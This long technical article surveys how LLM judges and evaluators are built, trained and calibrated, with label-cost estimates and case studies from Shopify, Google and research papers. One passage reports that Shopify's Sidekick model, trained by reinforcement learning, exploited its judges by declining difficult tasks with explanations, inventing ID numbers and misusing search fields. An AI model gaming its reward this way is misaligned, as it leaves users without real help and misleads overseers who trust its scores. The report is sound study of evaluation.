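Prometheus beat GPT-4 on its own test but did badly on pairs. The figures in the table come from scoring each reply separately and taking the higher score. When the researchers asked it to choose directly, it matched only 16–29% of the verdicts. JudgeLM and PandaLM, which had learned to compare pairs, were poor at scoring single replies. (GPT-4 supplied the correct answers for the JudgeLM and Prometheus tests, so its own results there are hard to interpret.)

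Evaluators transferred much better between similar tasks. On PandaLM's own test, JudgeLM came within a point of PandaLM, and Auto-J, a larger model, scored higher than PandaLM. Changing the form of the task hurt performance more than changing the dataset.

The four judges, all trained on single exchanges, also did poorly on conversations. They were right 49–55% of the time on the two-turn conversations in MT-Bench, compared with 67% for GPT-4. On the trick questions in LLMBar, every judge scored below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that they had learned to reward superficial polish.

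New instructions had little effect. Auto-J classified messages as toxic or harmless with 87.4% accuracy when its prompt specified toxicity and 87.7% with its unchanged general prompt. Prometheus did slightly worse with the specific prompt. If the coach wrote a new policy into the prompt of such a judge, the verdicts might hardly change. Both judges also output ratings without a pass mark, so the researchers had to use labels to find the cut-off that best separated toxic from harmless messages.

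Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had turned each LLM into a task-specific classifier, which sorts replies into the categories of its training data and has lost much of its ability to follow instructions. To check this, they trained three new evaluators on each judge's data. The first was Vicuna, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters, which wrote its verdict as text. The second was the same model with a new final layer that output the verdict directly. The third was DeBERTa, which is about a twentieth of the size and can't hold a conversation.

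The ability to write text added almost nothing to performance. The three models scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3% on the JudgeLM test, and their correlations on the Prometheus test were 0.83, 0.85 and 0.84. DeBERTa fell behind only on the Auto-J test, possibly because many of the examples were too long for it.

The three evaluators also agreed with one another more than with the correct labels, so they must have shared many mistakes. On the JudgeLM test, their verdicts had F1 scores (a measure of overlap from 0 to 100) of 83–85 against one another and 68–72 against the correct labels. Training on the same labels had made very different models nearly the same as evaluators.

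These judges date from 2023, and models had supplied most of their training labels. But a newer evaluator had a similar weakness. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested DynaGuard-8B, a guard model (an evaluator that checks messages for rule violations). Its developers had trained it to read whatever policy a company puts in the prompt. The researchers took conversations that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard switched to "safe" in 36% of cases, while Qwen3-4B, a smaller general model with no such training, switched in 64%. The comparison may make Qwen3-4B look better than it is, because it was poor at spotting violations even with the full policy. But DynaGuard also lost 7.4 points of accuracy when the same rules appeared in a different order, which shouldn't affect an evaluator that applies each rule separately.

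### Evaluators trained on many tasks

The obvious remedy is to train the evaluator on so many tasks that it learns to follow criteria in general. In *Foundational Autoraters*, Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024) gathered 5.3 million human judgments from 102 public tasks and wrote instructions for each task. They trained a 24-billion-parameter Google model, which they named FLAMe, to predict the human judgment from the instructions and the text. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) took the same approach at Salesforce with 2.5 million examples, some with synthetic labels. Their FARE evaluators handle five kinds of task, including checking a single answer without a reference.

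Yu and colleagues instead tried to cover a wide range of criteria. They wrote 200 principles, such as avoiding jargon or using an encouraging tone, trained their RewardAnything model on 150 of them and tested it on the other 50. Paramasivam and Rajkumar trained their evaluator, RubriX, on 2,284 criteria. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts for each evaluator, the model it started from and a general model with no training on the task.

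| Evaluator | What the test asks | Starting model | After training | General model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAMe | Better reply (RewardBench) | 62.9 | 86.0 | 85.9 (GPT-4) |
| FLAMe | Does the document support the claim? | 54.8 | 81.1 | 80.6 (GPT-4) |
| FLAMe | Better long answer | 70.3 | 74.2 | 77.0 (GPT-4) |
| FLAMe | Better line of poetry | 54.2 | 53.6 | 56.9 (GPT-4) |
| FARE-20B | Correct reply (JudgeBench) | 59.4 | 64.3 | 84.9 (GPT-5) |
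| FARE-20B | Right use of software tools | 61.3 | 76.7 | 75.8 (GPT-5) |
| RewardAnything | Reply that best fits a new principle | 71.3 | 81.9 | 82.5 (GPT-4.1) |
| RubriX | Correct level on a new criterion | 49.8 | 75.4 | 57.1 (Jev) |

Broad training transfers to some tasks outside the training data, with the largest gains where that data contained something similar. FLAMe's training data included about a dozen fact-checking datasets, and the model improved by 26 points on new ones but not at all on poetry. FARE gained 15 points on tool use, for which its developers had created extra examples, but only 5 on JudgeBench, where it remained far behind GPT-5.

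Both projects also show that more examples from the target task still help after training on millions of others. Vu and colleagues trained FLAMe for 50 more steps, about 400 examples, on four datasets chosen to suit RewardBench. Its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 86.0% to 87.8%, but its accuracy on a test of text continuations fell from 69.9% to 57.5%. They also noticed that progress on RewardBench was only weakly related to progress on their other tests.

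In FARE's experiment with code, training on 2.5 million general examples improved the evaluator's verdicts on the quality of software tests by 11.7 points over the starting model. Training on another 15,000 examples, all about code, added 10.5 points.

The training method matters as well as the breadth of the data. RewardAnything learned by reinforcement learning, receiving a higher reward the closer its verdicts came to the correct ranking. When Yu and colleagues instead trained the same model to copy the correct rankings, its accuracy on new principles fell from 71.3% before any training to 62.3%. The narrowness that Huang and colleagues saw may therefore come partly from how the judges were trained. Removing the written principles from RewardAnything's training and testing cut its accuracy from 81.9% to 67.4%. Three conventional reward models scored between 63.0% and 71.4%.

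However, a new principle about tone or style is much closer to the training data than a company's private policy would be. RubriX's results show this gap better. Its score of 75.4% is for new criteria from the same sources as its training data, and models supplied more than 90% of the correct answers in that test. On eight test sets with human labels and less familiar rubrics, Jev, a commercial general-purpose judge, was more accurate than RubriX on six. On the other two, the most accurate judge was the model RubriX was built from, without RubriX's training. Paramasivam and Rajkumar recommend RubriX mainly to developers who can fine-tune it on rubrics like their own.

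Guard models are the closest comparison to the bank and the coach, because they apply a particular organization's rules. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained one on 10,939 examples covering policies of up to 100 rules. It was right 89.3% of the time on new examples from their own dataset but only 71.8% on DynaBench, a policy test from another group. Some of that difference may be because DynaBench is harder. *UniGuard* (2026) is a cleaner test because it compared the same small model before and after extra training. Adding training policies from one benchmark raised the model's score on that benchmark from 64.8 to 70.3, but its scores on two others barely changed.

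The coach would therefore do best to start with a strong general judge or a broadly trained evaluator, since either can probably apply a plain rule such as "answer questions about debt". The coach's own labels should first cover replies that the written policy doesn't settle, such as "Many people clear expensive debt first, but it depends on your situation."

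## How many labels does it take, and how does waiting for them delay a release?

Published evaluators have used between a few hundred and several million human labels. The number depends on the kind of evaluator, how many criteria it applies, how often reviewers make mistakes and how rare bad replies are.

### From hundreds to millions

A prompted judge needs labels only to check its verdicts and improve its prompt. Shopify, which provides software for online shops, used more than 600 labelled examples to calibrate a panel of four LLM judges, according to ZenML's *Teaching Refusal Behavior Through Automated Data Curation with LLM Judge Consensus* (2026). The judges had to recognize requests that Shopify's assistant couldn't fulfil and should refuse.

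A small classifier has to learn the whole task from its labels. *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification* (2024) measured how many labels it takes to match a general LLM on eight text classification tasks. The average was about 100, but allowing for variation in performance raised the number by 100–200%. Tasks with only two categories needed significantly more, so a pass-or-fail evaluator probably would too. General models have also improved since 2024, so matching one probably takes more labels now.

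Large companies have used far more labels. *Snorkel DryBell* (Bach, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) describes two Google classifiers, one for detecting a topic and one for detecting a category of products. Google had 175,000 hand-labelled examples for the topic and 50,000 for the products. The table compares these counts with those for some evaluators of chatbot replies. In two of the rows, people's labels only calibrated or checked an existing judge.

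| Evaluator | Human labels | Use of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shopify's refusal judges | More than 600 examples | Calibrating four prompted judges |
| GPT-4 on MT-Bench | About 3,000 votes | Checking a prompted judge |
| ADEM | 4,104 replies | Training a small network |
| Google's product classifier | 50,000 examples | Training a classifier for one category |
| Google's topic classifier | 175,000 examples | Training a classifier for one topic |
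| FLAMe | 5.3 million judgments | Training one evaluator on 102 tasks |

The more criteria a rubric has, the fewer labeled failures there are for each. If the budgeting coach has 100 failed replies and each fails just one of the rubric's four criteria, the evaluator gets an average of 25 failures per criterion, with only a handful for some.

Mistakes in the labels raise the number too. Suppose clear replies deserve to pass 30 percentage points more often than vague ones, but reviewers give the wrong verdict on a random 10% of replies. The labels will then show a gap of only 24 points. With an error rate of ε, the gap shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε, and the number of labels it takes to detect the gap grows by a factor of about

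$$\frac{1}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

The coach would need 1.6 times as many labels at an error rate of 10% and 2.8 times as many at 20%. More labels don't help if the reviewers all misread the policy in the same way, because the evaluator will learn the misreading.

### Rare failures

Most of a reviewer's time goes on replies that turn out to be fine. If 1% of a chatbot's replies are bad, 10,000 randomly chosen replies will contain about 100 failures. With three reviewers spending two minutes on each reply, the work takes

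$$10{,}000 \times 3 \times 2 = 60{,}000 \text{ minutes} = 1{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

At $20 an hour, 1,000 hours of labeling costs $20,000, and three people working full time would need more than eight weeks to do it. Rarer failures take proportionally more hours to find. If one reply in 1,000 fails, finding 100 failures would take 10,000 hours.

A hundred failures is a reasonable target. If an evaluator catches 80 of them, its true catch rate could plausibly be from 71% to 87%. If it catches eight of ten, the range is 49% to 94%.

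Using three reviewers helps because people raise false alarms, just as judges do. At a 2% error rate, one reviewer would wrongly fail about 200 good replies here, twice the number of real failures. Requiring two of three reviewers to agree on a fail cuts that number to about 12 if they make their mistakes independently, though they often won't on ambiguous replies.

To save time, one reviewer could read every reply and the other two could check only those that the first marked as failures. This would take about 350 hours instead of 1,000, but nobody would catch the failures that the first reviewer missed. The shop could save even more time by having a prompted judge pick out suspicious replies for people to label, but most of the labelled failures would be ones that the judge can already detect.

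### Labels from experts

The coach's replies need a reviewer who understands debt and who may charge far more than $20 an hour. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, gives some idea of how much expert work a broad evaluation can take. It tests chatbots on 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians from 60 countries contributed to it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The physicians wrote the criteria for grading the replies, about 48,000 in total according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, or nearly ten per conversation. If each criterion took five minutes to write and check, at an assumed $100 an hour, the criteria alone would have taken 4,000 hours and cost $400,000.

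Developers can reuse that work, however, to test a new model on the same 5,000 conversations without hiring more doctors. GPT-4.1 applies the criteria to each reply, and OpenAI found that its judgments matched physicians' about as well as physicians matched one another. A hospital whose chatbot handles other kinds of conversation would still need criteria for those.

OpenAI's follow-up test, which consists of clinicians' own chats with a model, used even more expert review per example. At least three physicians judged every example over three phases, according to OpenMFM's slides about the test, *HealthBench Professional* (2026).

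Smaller companies struggle to get any expert time. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on LLMs. Three mentioned the expense of recruiting specialists. One had tried using colleagues as testers, but they found the work boring and time-consuming.

### Shopify's Sidekick

Shopify's *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems*, based on a 2025 talk, is an unusually detailed account of building a judge from expert labels. Shopify's assistant, Sidekick, helps merchants run their online shops, for example by finding all the customers who live in Toronto. The company stopped relying on carefully chosen test cases and sampled real conversations instead. At least three product experts labelled the conversations on several criteria.

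The experts' kappa with one another was 0.69, which Shopify treated as the highest score a judge could reach. Its first judge had a kappa of 0.02, barely better than chance. Repeatedly rewriting the prompt raised this to 0.61. Shopify then randomly replaced the judge with a person, and considered the judge trustworthy if it was hard to tell which verdicts came from it. The account doesn't give the number of conversations or the hours of expert time. If Shopify measured the 0.61 on the same conversations it had used to improve the prompt, the figure is probably a little high.

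Shopify then used its judges to train Sidekick's model by reinforcement learning. The model wrote several replies to each request, the judges scored them, and training made replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. But the model learned to exploit the judges. Sometimes it explained why it couldn't help instead of attempting a difficult task. It also made up ID numbers, and it searched customers' tags when it should have used the proper field. When asked for customers whose account status was "enabled", for instance, it searched for the tag "enabled".

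Shopify had to update the judges and its automatic syntax checks to catch these tricks. The judges' average correlation with people rose from 0.66 to 0.75, and the syntax checks' accuracy from about 93% to 99%. Even then, the quality of whole conversations only matched what Shopify had already achieved by training on good examples. The original labels probably contained few such tricks, since the model hadn't learned them yet, so high agreement with those labels didn't guarantee good verdicts later.

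In a more recent post, Shopify recommends starting much smaller, with the two best experts each labeling 25 random conversations independently before anyone labels at scale. A kappa of about 0.2 means the rubric is ambiguous and needs rewriting. At two minutes per conversation, this takes the pair less than two hours in total. It is a good way to find unclear wording, but 25 conversations are too few to measure kappa precisely. If only 1% of replies are bad, there is a 78% chance that the sample contains no bad replies.

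Sidekick also keeps gaining new skills, such as analyzing sales or generating images, and labels for one skill don't show whether the judge is right about another. Toloka, a vendor that labels conversations for Shopify, argues that every new skill needs its own quality signal. Toloka profits from that conclusion, but it is consistent with Shopify's own advice to build a separate, narrow judge for each aspect of quality.

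Toloka describes the work on one skill, which turns a merchant's description of a group of customers into a database query. Toloka's labellers graded conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts, and Shopify reviewed a sample of their labels each week. Changing only the prompt raised the judge's accuracy, averaged over the possible verdicts, from 75% to 89% in a month. The skill already had users, so Toloka had real conversations to label.

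### No conversations before release

A careful team won't release a new skill until an evaluator shows that it works, but the team can't trust the evaluator without labels. Realistic labels need conversations with real users, which only begin after the release. One person whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed said that, before a release, "I don't know what good looks like".

Shopify faced this problem with a Sidekick skill that turns a request in plain English into an automated workflow, such as an email that goes out after a certain kind of order. It had no conversations to train on, but merchants had already built thousands of workflows by hand. Shopify sampled these and had an LLM write a request that could have led to each one. It trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, on these pairs of requests and workflows and tested it on 300 handmade examples. An LLM judge compared each workflow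 the model produced with the reference answer.

The new model was as good by every measure as the prompted model it was meant to replace. Shopify then gave it 1% of the traffic, and merchants turned on its workflows 35% less often than the old model's. The handmade tests covered the requests Shopify had expected, but real merchants also wanted to edit existing workflows, set up emails and connect outside services, and some just had a question.

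The small release provided the missing conversations. Shopify's staff labelled hundreds of them, adjusted a new judge until its scores matched the human labels, and used it to find the kinds of request that went wrong. Emails accounted for 25% of failures. After adding training examples for these kinds of request, the company closed the gap in two weeks.

### What teams do in the meantime

Many teams have people check the replies. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed developers of AI agents, LLM systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Among 31 respondents whose agents were in use or in a pilot, 74% relied on human checks and 52% on LLM judges. The researchers also interviewed teams separately, and every team that used an LLM judge also had people review some of the output. People typically reviewed the outputs that the judge scored below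 a threshold, plus a random sample of the rest, for example 5%.

The people who build a product often do these checks themselves. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 27 companies with AI products for *AlphaEval*. At 19 of them, developers did the testing as a side task. Seven had no explicit criteria for a good result, and seventeen had little confidence that updating the model improved their product.

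In a stricter form of manual review, the chatbot only drafts replies and an employee approves or corrects each one. If the kettle shop has 500 conversations a day with one reply each, and checking a draft takes a minute, the checking is a full-time job. This cancels much of the saving from having a chatbot, but every approval or correction is also a label. The labels will be somewhat too favorable if busy employees approve drafts without checking them carefully.

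Small pilots limit the number of people who see a bad reply. Some companies start with their own employees, because mistakes matter less and someone can step in. But employees know the products and may not ask what a confused customer would. A pilot with customers gives more realistic conversations, but a small business may wait a long time for enough of them. Shopify has millions of merchants, so even 1% of its traffic is informative. A pilot with 1% of the kettle shop's traffic would produce five conversations a day. Collecting 10,000 would take about five and a half years, compared with 20 days if every customer used the chatbot.

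An interviewee told van der Maden and colleagues that some teams "launch without evaluating". Another described finding problems late in development, when everyone decided to go live and deal with them later. The problems then tended to stay because nobody wanted to pay to fix them. If the kettle shop did this with a 1% failure rate, about five customers a day would get a bad reply, and the shop would hear only from the ones who complained.

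### How long releases wait

The evidence that a shortage of labels delays releases is mostly anecdotal. None of these surveys measured how long a product waited for labels or compared teams that had labels with teams that didn't. Since some teams release without an evaluator, the shortage may harm quality more than it delays releases.

The most specific account of a delay comes from a single interview by Pan and colleagues. One team spent months creating about 40 test scenarios and another six months expanding the set to roughly 100. Each scenario included an environment, a problem and a solution, which is much more work than judging one reply. Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed had no such test set and relied on other methods, such as user feedback or comparing two versions of the product on live traffic.

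Google had a similar problem before chatbots became common. Its engineers were responsible for hundreds of classifiers, and Bach and colleagues wrote in 2018 that updating these was "often the critical blocker" to launching products and features. They also mentioned waits of "months or longer" for labels, but they were describing industry in general and didn't measure a delay at Google. In one case, Google expanded a product category to include accessories and parts, and then had to relabel or discard every example labelled "not in this category". Even the old positive examples made the new classifier slightly worse.

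Google's alternative was Snorkel DryBell, a system that replaces most hand labels with rules. A developer writes several rules, each a short program that labels an example or abstains. One might look for keywords, and another might use an existing model's output. The system estimates each rule's accuracy from how often the rules agree, then combines their outputs into labels for training a classifier.

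It may seem odd that agreement alone can reveal accuracy, but a small case shows how it works. Suppose rules A, B and C make independent mistakes and never abstain. If rule A is right with probability $a$, let $c_A = 2a - 1$, and define $c_B$ and $c_C$ in the same way. For any two rules, twice their agreement rate minus 1 equals the product of their $c$ values. If A and B agree on 74% of examples, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, the three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then

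$$c_A = \sqrt{\frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24}} = 0.8$$

so rule A is right 90% of the time, as long as the rules are generally better than chance. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C, without a single human label.

For the expanded product category, one developer wrote eight rules, and the resulting classifier matched one trained on 12,000 hand labels. For the topic classifier, ten rules applied to 684,000 unlabelled examples did as well as 80,000 hand labels. Both classifiers still scored about 5 points lower on F1 than the ones trained on all of Google's hand labels. Google also started with development sets of about 15,000 labelled examples. The method suits topics and products because keywords often identify them, but the coach couldn't use keywords to judge whether "it depends on your situation" was good advice.

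## Can a prompted judge do the work until labels exist?

A prompted judge can assess whether "it depends on your situation" is good advice, which a keyword rule can't, and it can start before anyone has labelled a reply. The coach still has to explain in a rubric what good advice looks like. Few people get this right the first time, so the coach needs to compare the judge's verdicts with their own and revise the rubric, usually more than once.

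### Drafting and revising the rubric

*Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a guide based on work with more than 30 companies, recommends choosing one expert, here the coach, to decide what is acceptable. If the chatbot has no users yet, an LLM can invent questions from different kinds of customer for the chatbot to answer. The coach passes or fails each reply and writes a critique that a new employee could understand. About 30 replies are enough to start, and the coach continues until no new kinds of failure appear.

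The developer fixes any obvious faults in the chatbot, then builds the judge's prompt from the policy and some of the critiques. The judge and the coach grade the same replies, and the developer looks into each disagreement. Suppose the judge passes "Many people clear expensive debt first, but it depends on your situation", but the coach fails it because the chatbot should have asked for the card's interest rate. The developer could add a line to the rubric that allows "it depends" only if the reply asks for the missing facts.

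The guide's author used this procedure at Honeycomb, a software company whose assistant turns plain English into database queries. After three rounds, the judge agreed with the company's expert more than 90% of the time. About half the queries were bad, so the judge couldn't have reached that rate by passing nearly everything. Shopify also had to rewrite its judge's prompt repeatedly.

High agreement on the replies used for revision can be misleading, so the developer should keep some labelled replies aside for a final test. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), researchers labelled 540 texts for faithfulness to their input data and revised the prompt of a judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to match the labels. They then tested the prompt on 108 other texts. DeepSeek's agreement with the labels, measured by weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses,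 fell from 0.555 to 0.350. A second judge, Kimi, barely changed, going from 0.712 to 0.711. The researchers had revised the prompt by watching DeepSeek's verdicts, so they had probably fitted it to DeepSeek's mistakes on the original texts.

The final test also has to be large enough. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), adding labelled examples to a judge's prompt raised its alignment with people from 0.80 to 0.86. But the test had only ten questions, so a few changed scores could produce a gain that large.

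### Criteria that emerge during grading

People often don't know their criteria until they start grading. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which nine practitioners used a tool called EvalGen to build automatic checks for an LLM that picked out well-known names from tweets. EvalGen suggests criteria, writes several possible checks for each one and keeps the check that best matches the user's grades.

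Five of the nine wanted new criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two at first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most of the items were proper nouns. Another noticed that some outputs contained "#Nike" and others "Nike", and had to decide whether a name taken from a hashtag was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this person said. Shankar and colleagues use the term "criteria drift" for this problem, in which people need criteria to grade outputs but have to do some grading to find out what their criteria are.

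Early labels may therefore reflect a standard that the grader has since abandoned. One practitioner gave an acceptable output a bad grade to be consistent with earlier grades. If the coach decides after 30 replies that the chatbot must ask about interest rates, some earlier passes become wrong. With a prompted judge, the coach can edit the rubric and regrade the 30 replies in an hour, whereas a trained evaluator might require relabeling thousands.

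The study was small, and each session allowed at most 40 minutes with the tool. But more time might not have settled the criteria, because they depended on the outputs, and a new version of a chatbot can fail in new ways. Similarly, Honeycomb's expert realized from reading the judge's critiques that he had been inconsistent about unusual cases.

Choosing the right criteria can matter more than collecting more grades. Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, an automatic system that chooses its own criteria. EvalGen used criteria chosen by people and 16 graded outputs per task, while SPADE used grades for every output in each task (84 or 100). On product descriptions, EvalGen's checks caught 73% of the bad outputs and SPADE's caught 49%. On medical transcripts, both caught 33%. Neither system was ready for use, since both rejected 39% of the good product descriptions.

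### GrowLoop: a rubric from 50 conversations

In *GrowLoop* (2026), Lin, Gao and colleagues at Amap, Alibaba's navigation service, automated most of the drafting and revision. They wanted to judge how human a chatbot sounds, which people recognize easily but struggle to define. They started with 50 conversations, each with four possible replies. Three experts rated every reply 0 (fatal flaw), 1 (poor) or 2 (good), and the researchers kept only the conversations where the experts agreed on all four replies.

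LLM agents turned these 200 rated replies into two rubrics. An agent first studied existing benchmarks to learn how good rubrics are structured. For each conversation, it then worked out why the experts might have preferred some replies to others. Some flaws, such as invented facts, had earned a reply a 0 regardless of its merits, and the agent put these into a safety rubric. It merged everything else into a quality rubric of 15–25 criteria (18 in the final version), each with a weight and a description of what earns each score from 1 to 5.

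The rubrics are separate because the safety rubric has to catch every fatal flaw, while the quality rubric has to capture small differences. A reply that fails the safety rubric scores 0 overall, and any other reply gets its quality score.

Both rubrics then went through a revision loop:

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores the 200 replies using the rubric, or only the 133 without a fatal flaw in the case of the quality rubric.
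2. The system compares its scores with the experts' and lists the disagreements.
3. An agent looks for a common cause in the wording of the rubric.
4. The agent revises the rubric, and the loop repeats until agreement reaches 90% for safety or 85% for quality.

The safety rubric reached 91.5% after six rounds. The quality rubric took ten rounds to rise from 65.4% to 86.6%.

One disagreement involved a user who kept rejecting the chatbot's attempts to talk. A model replied, "Understood, I'll stop. I'll just keep you company quietly." The experts rated this 1, but the judge rated it 2. The agent traced the error to the criterion on length, which rewarded anything relevant to the topic, and changed it to reward only what the user had asked for. The new wording also corrected the judge's score on a similar conversation that the agent hadn't seen.

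With so few replies, an agent could reach the thresholds by writing a special rule for every mistake. GrowLoop guards against this in several ways. Before accepting a revision, it sets aside the reply that prompted the change and checks that the revision still fixes other disagreements of the same type. Every addition to the rubric requires a deletion elsewhere, and the total length has a fixed limit. For the quality rubric, one agent proposes changes, a second challenges them and a third reconciles the two.

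For the final test, the three experts rated 712 replies to 178 new conversations. All three agreed on only 364 replies. The researchers paired these within each conversation, which made 355 pairs, and checked whether each method picked the same winner as the experts or correctly called a tie. The "correct winner" column leaves out pairs the experts tied and gives half credit when a method calls a tie, so guessing would score about 0.50.

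| Method | Exact match, ties included | Correct winner | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GrowLoop | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| ICAI (principles drawn from preferences) | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| OpenJudge (automatically written rubric) | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Prompted judge with three examples | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Prompted judge, no rubric or examples | 0.25 | 0.42 | −0.21 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (reward model) | 0.22 | 0.39 | −0.20 |

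The prompted judge without a rubric did worse than guessing. Lin and colleagues think it favored long, detailed replies, while the experts preferred short, sympathetic ones. A company that used such a judge without checking it would have pushed its chatbot toward replies the experts liked less. GrowLoop's rubric and ICAI's principles both fixed this, and GrowLoop beat ICAI almost entirely because it was better at recognizing ties.

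The test probably makes GrowLoop look better than it is. The system generated the new conversations using its own rubric as a guide, and replaced weak ones until the rubric's scores ranked four models in the expected order. The final test also has no agreement rate for single replies. The published rate of 86% comes from the 200 replies that were used to shape the rubric.

The experts also did more work than the figure of 50 conversations suggests. The published totals imply that they agreed on all four replies in 23 of the 178 test conversations. If agreement was equally rare in the original conversations, three experts would each have had to rate about 390 conversations, or 1,550 replies, to find 50 suitable ones.

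### Replies on which the experts disagree

GrowLoop has to match the experts only when they all agree. On other replies, Lin and colleagues require only that its verdict be reasonable. They argue that a majority vote would create a false standard because some disagreements are matters of taste. For instance, one person may find a brief reply cold while another finds it respectful.

This is fair to the judge, but it leaves almost half of the test replies without a measurable standard. Lin and colleagues support their approach with two examples. In one, all three experts gave a reply a passing or good score, but the judge criticized the chatbot for making a diagnosis and discouraging the user from seeing a doctor. The judge seems to have been right. But "reasonable" is vague enough that bad verdicts could also qualify, and a deployed judge can't identify which replies would divide the experts.

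The practitioner's guide recommends relying on one expert, which avoids the problem by making that person's taste the standard. This is legitimate for the coach's own product, but probably not for a hospital with several doctors.

### Choosing which replies to label

A developer can save labels by having people grade only the most informative replies, an approach known as active learning. Zhen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM-as-a-Judge through Active-Sampling-based Prompt Optimization*, applied it to a health-coaching chatbot at Samsung. Their method begins with an unlabelled set of conversations and a simple prompt. The judge scores each reply several times, at different settings for randomness and with the text reworded. The uncertainty of reply $x$ is the sum of two variances:

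$$U(x) = \text{Var}_{\text{temp}}(x) + \text{Var}_{\text{rephrase}}(x)$$

The first variance measures how much the score changes with the randomness setting, and the second measures how much it changes with the wording. A reply that always scores 2 has zero uncertainty, while one whose score varies between 0 and 3 has high uncertainty.

If people labelled only the most uncertain replies, they might end up with ten versions of the same question. The method therefore groups similar conversations and also rewards variety, measured by entropy:

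$$H = -\sum_{c} P_c \log P_c$$

Here $P_c$ is the share of the selected replies that come from group $c$. With five groups, $H$ is 1.61 if the selection is evenly spread and 0 if it all comes from one group. The method picks the batch with the best weighted combination of uncertainty and variety, and people label it. An LLM then compares the judge's scores with the labels, explains the differences, and rewrites the prompt.

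After five rounds, people had labelled about 16% of the training examples. Random selection and another common method needed 32–50% to reach similar accuracy. In some experiments the judge's errors rose again in later rounds because the prompt fitted the labelled examples too closely, so the researchers recommend stopping early.

The method can start without labels, but to test it, Zhen and colleagues used a fully labelled test set with 40% of the data, about four times as many examples as people labelled in the first five rounds. Choosing replies by the judge's uncertainty also won't catch a mistake that the judge makes every time, such as always passing the "seven years" reply. A person would see that reply only if the variety term or a random sample selected it.

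There are many other ways to rewrite a prompt automatically. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) tests five of them. In one, a stronger model writes twelve new rubrics, half of them from scratch, and the system keeps whichever version scores best on a small labelled set. No method was best in every setting. A developer with few labels would probably gain more from reading the disagreements than from searching for the ideal method.

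### Instructions made of numbers

A language model converts each token of its prompt into a vector before processing it. Soft prompt tuning replaces part of the written instruction with vectors learned from labels.

 Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, placed 32 extra vectors in front of the written prompt:

$$(p_1, \ldots, p_{32}, e_1, \ldots, e_n)$$

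The vectors $e_1$ to $e_n$ come from the ordinary text. The vectors $p_1$ to $p_{32}$ correspond to no words, and training adjusts only these so that the model's score matches the human score more often. Because the model stays unchanged, a company can use the same model for every criterion and store a small set of vectors for each one.

The researchers trained soft prompts for bias, toxicity and personalization in online shopping conversations. Qwen 3.5 9B, a fairly small open model, agreed with people better with these prompts than GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra did on all three criteria. The comparison favors Qwen somewhat, because the GPT judges had only a short rubric. Without any training, giving Qwen the human annotators' full guideline instead of that rubric raised its Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity from −0.40 to 0.76. The longer guideline had mixed effects on the other two criteria.

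Soft prompts don't solve the cold-start problem, since training these took 9,615 replies, each rated by three people. They also work only with the model they were trained on, and nobody can read or edit them. Qwen scored just as well after the researchers removed the written rubric, so the vectors themselves contained the standard. If the policy changes, the company needs new labels.

### Are trained evaluators still necessary?

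Some developers would keep using a prompted judge instead of training one. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* favors prompting over fine-tuning, except for specialized judges such as small classifiers. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) makes a similar case for written policies. Its two models read the developer's policy and reason about whether a message breaks it, so developers can change the policy without retraining. OpenAI recommends the models for new risks and for developers with too few examples to train a classifier.

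The gpt-oss-safeguard models follow policies fairly well for their size. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested each model on classifying a message under several policies at once, and counted an answer as correct only if every classification was right. The larger model got 46.3% right, compared with 43.2% for the general model gpt-5-thinking and 32.5% for the model it was built from. Accuracy on individual policies is higher than these scores. With five independent policies, for example, 86% accuracy on each would give about 47% overall.

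But OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and it suggests training one for more complex risks. OpenAI also used labels to build its own policy-reading judge, Safety Reasoner, which it trained by reinforcement learning from experts' verdicts.

Newer evidence also favors trained classifiers for large-scale monitoring. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognize 14 kinds of harmful content without reading a policy. They compared it with seven open models and gave the same policy to those that could take one. The table shows results for chatbot replies. F1 balances missed violations against false alarms, and the last column shows how many harmful replies each model caught when it could flag at most 5% of safe ones.

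| Model | F1 | Harmful replies caught |
|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 89.0% | 93.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (prompted) | 81.3% | 48.3% |

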